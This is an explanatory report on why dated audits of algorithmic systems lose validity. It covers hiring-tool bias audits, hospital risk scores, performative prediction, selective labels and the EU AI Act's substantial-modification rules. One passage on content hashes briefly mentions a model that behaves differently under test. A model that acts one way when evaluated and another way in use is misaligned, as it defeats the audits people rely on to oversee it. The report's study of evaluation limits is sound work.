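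A change in conditions can make a test result inaccurate even when the system treats every case exactly as it did in the test. Suppose the benefits agency's model flags 80% of applications that contain a false statement and 5% of those that do not. During the test, 100 of every 1,000 applications contain a false statement. The model flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. A recession then brings in many more honest applicants, so only 20 of every 1,000 applications contain a false statement. The model now flags 16 of those and 49 honest ones, so only 25% of its flags are correct. An investigator who still relies on the 64% figure will suspect too many honest people.

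An institution could let the model learn from recent applications to keep up with such changes, but it would then no longer be the model the auditor tested. If the institution locks the model, the first premise is safer, but the third gets weaker as the population changes, as happened with EuroSCORE.

### New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools

New York City has written the inference into law. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law took effect in July 2023.

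For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group selected. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by that of the most selected group. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.98. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

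The city's law sets no minimum ratio. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers do not have to act on the outcome of an audit under the city's guidance. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 on time therefore does not break this law, although it may be liable under discrimination law. An employer whose audit is 366 days old breaks this law every day it uses the tool.

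The deadline follows the calendar, and the statute has no provision on updates to the tool. If a vendor retrains its tool a week after the audit, the employer can keep relying on the old result for most of a year, unless somebody persuades a court that the retrained tool is a different tool. The published summary must include a "distribution date", but the city's rules define this as the date the employer began using the tool, so it does not identify the version. If a hiring tool used a model alias that changed as often as deepseek-chat, it could go through about six models between audits.

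The audited ratio may also differ from the ratio in practice because the employer uses a different cut-off score. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above it. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 450 ÷ 550, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, 122 men and 78 women, the ratio for the same tool and applicants is 78 ÷ 122, or 0.64.

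The audit may also describe other employers' applicants, because the rules let several employers share one audit based on pooled data. In some cases, the auditor may use test data that did not come from real use of the tool. Missing data can also change the result. In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing data could often push the ratio below 0.8 in real audits.

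Researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and by early November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report put the share of those companies that use applicant-tracking software above 98%. The gap does not prove that employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt, the problem that gave *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) its title.

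The city's enforcement was not resolving the doubt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called it "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. A vendor's guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

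The legal standard has also been changing. The audits measure disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 New York State explicitly added disparate impact to its human rights law, although its courts had already largely accepted the idea. An impact ratio from early 2025 therefore came to matter less to federal regulators but gained a firmer basis in state law, even if the tool and the applicants stayed the same.

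Since 1 January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in employment decisions, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. New York City's audit covers who gets selected but not which inputs the tool uses. A national employer whose tool used zip codes this way could therefore have had an excellent audit in 2025 and begun breaking Illinois law on 1 January without changing anything. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* lists more such laws, one in force in Connecticut since 1 October 2026 and one that follows in Colorado in January 2027.

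### What pinning, hashing and certification can repair

The simplest way for an institution to make a dated assessment last longer is to pin the model version, which supports the premise that the system is the same, at least as far as the model goes. Hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues gives some reason to think pinning works, since the OpenAI endpoints with no detected change included a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. But the customer's threshold, staff and procedures can still change, and so can the population. Pinning also postpones improvements, and it ends when the company retires the version.

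A content hash, a short code that software computes from a file, lets an evaluator verify the pin, because changing any part of the file will almost certainly change the code. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, identifies each deployment this way and keeps old ones available. An evaluator can record the code on the day of the test and later check that the host is offering the same files. No other company in the study offered an equivalent.

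Proving that a particular answer came from those files is harder. Cryptographers have built such proofs, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one method takes several minutes per proof for a medium-sized model. A faster method exists but needs the provider's cooperation. A hash also covers only the files that go into it, so it doesn't protect against changes in the population or a model that behaves differently under test.

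Certifiers can also test a range of conditions and state the limits in the certificate. The hospital's auditor might test the score at thresholds of 8% and 12%, on wards with younger and older patients, and with some laboratory results missing. The result then still applies after any change to the configuration or the conditions of use within the tested limits. This works best when the outcome only rises or only falls as the setting increases. The number of patients flagged at 10% must lie between the numbers at 8% and 12%, so two tests are enough to bound it. An impact ratio can rise and fall as the threshold changes, so tests at the two ends could miss a bad value in the middle. There are no intermediate values between two prompts, so each prompt needs its own test.

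The remaining option is to certify the developer's process instead of a particular version. The auditor checks how the company tests changes, who can approve a release and how quickly it can undo one. This suits a system that changes every week, because the certificate does not expire with each update. Certifying the process replaces the claim that the system is unchanged with the weaker claim that a company with good procedures will probably release good versions.

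Good procedures still miss problems, as Anthropic's did with the deletion bug in Claude Code. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but a minor change can also cause harm. The developer's process cannot cover what the customer does with the system. A company's procedures can also weaken as staff leave and deadlines get shorter, so a certificate for them is itself a point-in-time assessment.

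None of these measures keeps the standard up to date, so an institution should also keep the individual results behind an assessment. An employer that has stored each applicant's score, group and outcome can recalculate the ratio at a new cut-off, or under a new legal definition that uses the same data, without running another test. New York City requires employers to publish only a summary, and even that can be hard to find later. Gerchick and colleagues noticed a trend of employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had properly saved it, and they had to leave it out of their data.

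## What it means for a learning system to need correction

When an institution's last audit no longer applies, it has to judge its system again by comparing the outputs with a reference standard. A reference standard is the outcome, rule or value that people use to decide whether a system is right or wrong. The claim that a system needs correction is incomplete until somebody names the standard.

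*Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) describes software used by the airline TUI that treated every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child of about 77 pounds, though adult women also use the title and should have counted as about 152 pounds. In April 2021 British investigators found that the airline had been miscalculating its flight loads, and they attributed the error to cultural differences over who counts as a "Miss".

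The software correctly followed its rule, which equated "Miss" with a child, but it got passengers' weights wrong on flight after flight. Ananny argues that calling something an algorithmic error means taking a view of how the system ought to work, and that other people may see the same output and find no failure. Errors are still not a matter of taste, because once the airline agrees that the standard is weight, anyone with scales can check the software. But someone has to settle the standard first, and who that should be is a separate question.

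### Four explanations for a ratio of 1.3

The hypothetical hospital's score predicted 200 deteriorations in a month when the staff counted 260. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a monthly count that averages 200 should usually fall between about 170 and 230. Four other situations could each produce the same ratio of counted to predicted deteriorations. For simplicity, suppose the score gives only two estimates, 1% for 9,000 patients and 11% for the other 1,000, so it predicts 90 deteriorations in the first group and 110 in the second.

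A change in the inputs may have raised the ratio. Suppose 600 patients move from the 1% group to the 11% group, but their laboratory results arrive late and the score leaves them at 1%. It still predicts 200 deteriorations, while 260 patients deteriorate. The late and missing inputs that Kopanitsa found behind a real score's decline could work in this way. A sicker group of patients would not be enough to raise the ratio, because with timely results the score would predict 84 + 176 = 260 deteriorations and the ratio would be 1.

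The relation between inputs and outcome may have changed instead. If a new strain of influenza makes the same vital signs more dangerous, the true risks might be 1.3% and 14.3%, so 117 + 143 = 260 patients deteriorate even though every input is accurate. The opposite change made EuroSCORE overestimate risk, as patients with the same recorded risk factors became more likely to survive heart surgery.

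A third possibility is that the developer trained the score to predict the wrong outcome from the start. Suppose the hospital wants to know who will become dangerously ill, but the developer trained the score to predict transfers to intensive care because they are easy to find in hospital records. This month 260 patients become dangerously ill, of whom 200 get a bed in intensive care and 60 stay on the ward because the unit is full. The ratio stays at 1 until the hospital counts all the patients who became dangerously ill instead of just transfers, which raises it to 1.3.

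Finally, the hospital may have changed its definition of deterioration. Suppose a committee decides to include patients who need high-flow oxygen, which raises the total from 200 to 260. The score, the patients and the treatment have not changed.

| What happened | How the count reaches 260 | How the hospital could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs changed | The score puts 600 high-risk patients at 1% because their results are late | The excess is all among patients scored at 1%: 150 deteriorate, against 90 predicted |
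| The relation changed | The same readings now carry 1.3 times the risk | The excess appears in both groups, at the same ratio |
| The target was wrong from the start | The score predicts transfers, and 60 dangerously ill patients were never transferred | A count of transfers gives 200, and old records show a similar gap |
| The standard changed | The hospital now counts 60 patients whom it used to leave out | The old definition gives 200, and the committee's minutes give the date |

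In practice, two of these things can happen in the same month, but the distinction still affects what the hospital should do next. If it refitted the score to the month with late laboratory results, the new version would estimate the low group's risk at about 1.7%, because 150 of 9,000 patients deteriorated. That estimate would be far too high once the results arrived on time again. After a change of definition, the hospital may have nothing to repair and could keep using the old score for the question it was built to answer.

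### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known case of a wrong target is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied it at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to make a prediction about the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

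The researchers linked each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it. They repeated the swaps until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

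The problem arose because the developer had trained the score to predict medical costs as a stand-in for the need for care. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to reaching care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. A score that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

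The score predicted cost accurately. At the median score, patients' later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. An analyst who checked calibration every month, separately for each race, would have seen close agreement between predicted and actual costs. A drift monitor would not have flagged the fault, because nothing had drifted. Retraining the score on newer cost data would have reproduced the same pattern.

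*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels (the recorded outcomes on which a developer trains a model). An investigator can sometimes find out by comparing the recorded outcome with another measure of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared costs with blood tests. This is easier if the dataset's documentation explains what the label stands for. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents consensus recommendations that call for this explanation, and its examples include cost as a proxy for health need.

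Staff who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

One could defend the choice to predict cost because the programme was partly meant to save money, other companies and public agencies built their scores the same way, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used tools judged them by how well they predicted cost. The score worked well for an insurer that wanted to forecast its spending. The researchers trained three new scores to see what such an insurer would give up by predicting something else. The 3% of patients ranked highest by their cost score accounted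 for 16.5% of all costs, and 14.1% of these patients were Black. When they trained a score on chronic conditions instead, the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of costs, and 26.7% were Black. The second score is somewhat worse for budgeting but much better for identifying patients in need.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same fault. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to an index combining health and cost, without changing the training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, these figures understate the gap.

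### When a successful alarm looks wrong

The calculations for the invented hospital have so far ignored the ward team's visits. Suppose both estimates are right about what would happen without a visit. The team visits the 1,000 patients whose estimated risk is 11% and prevents 60 of the 110 deteriorations expected among them. Because the alarm works, both of the usual measures get worse. The staff count 90 + 50 = 140 deteriorations against 200 predicted, a ratio of 0.7. The score also seems to rank patients less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.73 to 0.63, because the patients it puts at high risk now fare more like everyone else.

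A manager who sees that only 5% of the patients scored at "11%" deteriorated may ask for the score to be refitted. The new version puts these patients at 5%, below the 10% threshold for a visit, so nobody visits them and 110 deteriorate. Total deteriorations return to 200, but the refitted score predicted 140, so the ratio is 1.43. Another refit restores the 11% estimate and the visits. If the refits continue, the score will alternate between the two versions, and whenever the lower one is in use, 60 more patients a month will deteriorate because nobody visits them.

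Conversely, if the developer fitted the score to months when the team was quick, and the team then lost half its nurses, the ratio would rise above 1. A ratio of 1.3 could also arise this way, and searching the software or the patient records would not reveal the cause.

The standard for judging a score needs to specify whether the score predicts what will happen or what would happen if nobody acted on it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a score of the second kind, from an early-warning system for sepsis called TREWS. The system estimates the probability that a patient will develop septic shock with standard care and no additional intervention. The hospital cannot check this prediction just by counting the patients who developed septic shock, because many high-risk patients do get the intervention.

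*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that anyone monitoring a system of this kind has to define the target in causal terms, and that this definition limits which data they can use. In the invented hospital, the patients at 1% are easy to check because their score doesn't prompt a visit. For the patients at 11%, the hospital needs to know how they would fare without a visit. It could look at those the team was too busy to visit, but a busy team probably skips the patients who look least ill.

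### Repeated retraining and stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this kind of feedback. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) for the population of cases, with their features and outcomes, that results when an institution acts on that model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case z. In ordinary machine learning the population is fixed, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Here the population depends on the model. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the population that θ* itself brings about:

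θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

If an institution retrains a stable model on fresh data, it gets the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount γ, which gives each round of training one clear best answer.
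- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β when the parameters or the data change.
- The population is not too sensitive to the model. A change of one unit in the parameters moves the population by at most ε, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that 30% of the patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra attention, and that nurses give more attention when the estimated risk is higher, so each percentage point of estimated risk lowers the actual rate by half a point. An estimate of 30% leads to an actual rate of 15%. A model retrained on that month's data predicts 15%, which brings less attention and a rate of 22.5%. With further retraining, the rate moves to 18.75%, then to about 20.6%, and eventually settles at 20%. If the loss is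 the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires ε to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. If each point of estimated risk lowered the rate by a full point, ε would be 1, and the estimates would alternate between 30% and 0% forever.

The invented hospital violates the third condition more severely. A tiny increase in an estimate, from just under 10% to just over, triggers the visits, so no value of ε is large enough to bound the response.

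Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these three conditions is missing. Even when all three hold, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the model reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates become small enough. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami relax the requirements somewhat by training each new model on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and they prove that this converges for a broader class of problems.

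The 2020 theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population. That assumption fails at a hospital with an influenza season, because the patient population changes even when the model doesn't. An analyst there would have trouble separating the model's feedback from ordinary drift.

A stable model no longer needs retraining, but another model may have a smaller error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. The chance of heads depends partly on the coin and partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 72.2% heads for a certain kind of coin, and 72.2% of the tosses come up heads. The model with the smallest squared error predicts 75%, although only 72.5% come up heads. This model is slightly miscalibrated, but its higher prediction makes heads more likely, so the tosses are easier to predict. If heads stood for a borrower's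 default, a bank could make its predictions more accurate by causing a few more borrowers to default.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable models are close to the most accurate ones when the feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved. With stronger feedback, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest average loss of any model. In some of these problems, repeated retraining leads to that model.

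### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Throughout that theory, success is measured by prediction error, but patients care about their outcomes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) ask whether people fare better or worse once doctors act on a model. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before.

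Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre used to treat all of these patients. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients with a predicted survival of at least six months. A model predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped.

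Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 70 of the slow-growing cases and 40 of the fast-growing cases survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the patients with slow-growing tumours, but without it only 25 of those with fast-growing tumours survive, so 15 more patients die in the first six months under the new policy. The AUROC still rises from 0.65 to 0.73 because the gap between the groups has widened, and a committee that tracked only the AUROC would judge the new policy a success.

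A calibration check would show that something had happened in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 25% survived. But refitting the model, the obvious repair, makes matters worse. The model will then predict 25%, the centre will go on withholding treatment, and 25% will survive. The model will be calibrated and stable, but its use will still harm the same patients.

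Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated before deployment can stay calibrated afterwards without a refit only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. If the same predictions match the outcomes both before and after deployment, the outcomes have not changed. Such a model has not helped anyone, so unchanged calibration is no evidence that a model improves care.

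The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, an old policy that treated everybody or nobody, and a mix of patients that stays the same. The paper's simulations measure only AUROC, so they do not test this result, and none of the paper's data come from patients. Outside that setting, a useful model could look calibrated by coincidence, which would hide its benefit. In the invented hospital, influenza might add 60 deteriorations among the flagged patients in the same month that the ward team prevents 60, and the ratio would be 1.

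Some systems in use also seem to predict well but do little for the people concerned. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews such cases and cites an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout had weak or no effects on students' success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a model helps. Some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes from the months before and after deployment is cheaper, but anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result.

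### Outcomes that nobody observes

Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. Suppose the model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients in that group. If the technology later improves enough to save them, nobody will notice, because none of them receives it.

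Some of those patients would have died even with the machine. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a prediction an operative self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that it changes how the outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. In the hospital's records, these patients look the same as those whom treatment would have saved, because both deaths appear as correct predictions.

In courts and banks, the outcome is often missing. A court can see whether a defendant comes to a hearing only if a judge released that defendant, and a bank can see whether an applicant repays only if it granted the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes it as Y = D × Y*. Y* is the outcome that would occur if the person were released or granted the loan, D is 1 if they were and 0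 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. A detained defendant therefore has a Y of 0, the same as a released defendant who came to court.

Suppose a score predicts that 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing. Judges release 700 of them, and 105 of those miss one. Nobody knows whether the other 300 would have come to court, so the total who would have missed a hearing could be anywhere from 105 to 405. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore between 0.53 and 2.03, and the score could be far too high, far too low or exactly right.

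An assumption can narrow the range. If the detained defendants would have missed hearings at least as often as the released ones (15%) and at most twice as often (30%), the total lies between 150 and 195 and the ratio between 0.75 and 0.98. Under this assumption, the score is at least slightly too high. *Robust Design and Evaluation* offers methods for calculating such bounds from recorded information about each case. The conclusion depends on the assumption, which a lawyer for the detained defendants could reasonably dispute.

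The court might instead compare predictions and outcomes only for released defendants. That works badly if judges know things that aren't in the data. A judge who notices that a defendant has no way to get to court may detain him despite a low score. The people released at each score are then more likely to appear in court than the score implies, so the score looks too high even if it is right for defendants as a whole.

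*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that, in general, data with this problem support only a range of answers. Getting a single figure requires assuming that among people with the same recorded details the decision to release is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of release. The second assumption can fail even if the first holds. If judges never release defendants with a certain record, the court has no outcomes for them, and giving more weight to other defendants cannot make up for it. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn that standard corrections for a biased sample often fail here even when the decision-makers had no hidden information.

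*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. In an adaptive system, this problem recurs with every update. If a bank lowers the maximum predicted risk it accepts from 20% to 10%, its default rate will probably fall even though the model is no more accurate. The bank also stops observing outcomes for the applicants about whom it was least certain, so retraining on the remaining borrowers will give the model even less information about the people it turns away.

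Institutions can collect some of the missing evidence by random sampling, though a court can hardly release defendants at random to test a score. A bank could lend small sums to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. The benefits agency has the opposite gap, since its investigators learn the truth only about the applications that the model flags. It could have them investigate a random sample of the others as well.

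### When two standards conflict

Even an institution that knows every outcome may find that its system is right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose the first benefits agency investigates every application for a month and learns which ones contain a false statement. The model gives each application either a 50% or a 5% probability of containing one, and the agency flags those above its 30% threshold. False statements are more common in district A than in district B.

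| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications scored 50% and flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Applications scored 5% and paid at once | 700 | 900 |
| Applications with a false statement | 150 + 35 = 185 | 50 + 45 = 95 |
| Flags that are correct | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Honest applicants flagged | 150 of 815 (18%) | 50 of 905 (6%) |
| False statements missed | 35 of 185 (19%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |

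The model is perfectly calibrated in both districts. Half of the applications scored at 50% contain a false statement, as do one in twenty of those scored at 5%, so an investigator can read a flag the same way in either district. But honest applicants in district A are three times as likely to wait for an investigator as those in district B, and the agency misses a much larger share of the false statements in B.

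The conflict does not come from a poor choice of numbers. Let p be the share of applications with a false statement, c the share of those that the agency catches, and v the share of flags that are correct. Then

share of honest applicants flagged = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

In this example, calibration makes v the same in both districts. If the agency also caught the same share of false statements in each, c would be the same, and only p would differ. The district with more false statements would then have the higher rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate, v and c can all match across the districts only in special cases, such as when the districts have the same p or the model never flags an honest applicant.

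The agency could equalize the false-alarm rates by flagging another 123 or so of the low-scored applications in district B, about 6 of which contain a false statement. The share of honest applicants flagged would then be 18% in both districts, but only a quarter of the flags in B would be correct, compared with half in A. The agency would still miss 41% of the false statements in B, and it would have delayed 117 more honest people.

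Researchers therefore have to choose which standard to test. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. They examined calibration because it was closest to how hospitals used the score, to find the patients with the greatest needs. For an honest applicant who needs an emergency payment, the false alarm rate may be the more natural standard, since it describes her chance of a delay.

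The two standards can also give different results over time. Suppose a factory in district B closes next year and the district's applications come to resemble those in district A, with 300 scored at 50% and 700 at 5%. The model is still calibrated, and the gap in false alarms has closed even though no one changed the system. An official monitoring calibration would find nothing to correct in either year, while one monitoring false alarms would report a fault only in the first.

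## Substantial modification: which changes call for a new assessment

An institution can't commission a full assessment after every change to its system, even if it knows exactly what standard the system should meet. Lawmakers therefore try to separate routine changes from substantial modifications, which are large enough to legally require a new assessment. The EU's AI Act defines substantial modification in general terms. The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit planned changes for approval in advance, and some other rules use a numerical threshold.

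### The definition in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI that affects the safety of certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An outside body assesses some systems, while providers may assess others themselves.

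Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that under Article 43(4) the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer makes the modification, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

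The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the cases that lawyers discuss are still hypothetical. The rules will apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

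The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, is slightly broader than the binding definition in Article 3(23). The recital calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. The article requires that the change does affect compliance. If a hospital's vendor moved its deterioration score to a new operating system and every output stayed the same, the recital would suggest a new assessment, but the article probably would not require one.

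Both versions of the definition apply only when the system changes. EuroSCORE's formula stayed the same while its estimates became badly wrong, so neither version would have prompted a review.

### Changes fixed in advance

If every adaptation by a learning system counted as a substantial modification, its provider would have to reassess the system each time it adapted. Article 43(4) therefore makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

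A provider cannot know in advance what a model will learn, but it can specify a retraining procedure and set limits on the result. The vendor of the deterioration score might retrain it every month on the previous year's admissions and require the observed-to-expected ratio to stay between 0.9 and 1.1 in every age group. Without such a limit, the vendor could follow its procedure correctly and still release a version that no longer worked for patients over 80.

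Changes that people make by hand can also fall outside the definition if the provider foresaw or planned them, but the wording is looser. Recital 128 requires the provider of a learning system to have both determined the changes in advance and assessed them. Article 3(23) requires only that the provider foresaw or planned a change in its assessment. Read literally, this would let a provider list a future change without testing it. A regulator could answer that listing an untested change is not assessment in any useful sense, and the changed system would still have to meet the Act's requirements.

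### A recruitment tool changed in five ways

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor had the tool assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. The tool's purpose has changed, and the new data and video analysis may change the risks.

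CERRE also describes four smaller changes, for which the answer is less clear.

| Change | Reason to call it substantial | Reason to call it routine |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The assessment covered only entry-level retail jobs | The tool still screens outside applicants, and the software is the same |
| HR retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups | The new data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned for retraining |
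| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own interface | Different people make the shortlist | The code and training data stay the same, and the vendor provided the controls |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Predictive accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for such upgrades |

The retailer's wider use of the tool is hard to classify. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documents, and ranking applicants for a job as finance director is outside that purpose. But the definition of substantial modification covers only changes to a system, and the retailer has changed only how it uses the tool. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify how far a use can expand within one listed purpose before the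 expansion becomes substantial.

Changing the weights can greatly affect individual applicants. Suppose the tool gives 70% of the weight to a skills test and 30% to continuous employment, each scored out of 100, and shortlists everyone with a total of at least 70. An applicant who spent three years caring for a child scores 90 on the test and 40 on continuity, so her total is 75. HR then reverses the weights and lowers the cut-off to 60. Her total falls to 55, so she is no longer shortlisted despite the lower cut-off. An applicant with 60 on the test and 90 on continuity, who previously missed the shortlist with 69, now makes it with 81.

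Whether this change is substantial should depend on what the vendor assessed. If it tested weights for the skills test between 60% and 80%, a setting of 30% is outside the assessment, even if the slider on the screen goes down to zero. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that customers generally can't substantially modify an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function. An adjustable interface may be an exception. A retailer that moved the slider outside the tested range could become responsible for the technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and registration in an EU database. Vendors could avoid much of this risk by locking the controls to the range they tested.

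A vendor that installs a new underlying model knows that something has changed, but it may not know when the model's supplier updates the model without telling it. The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who made the change, so such an update could still qualify. CERRE found few rules in the Act on how companies in the supply chain should notify one another of modifications.

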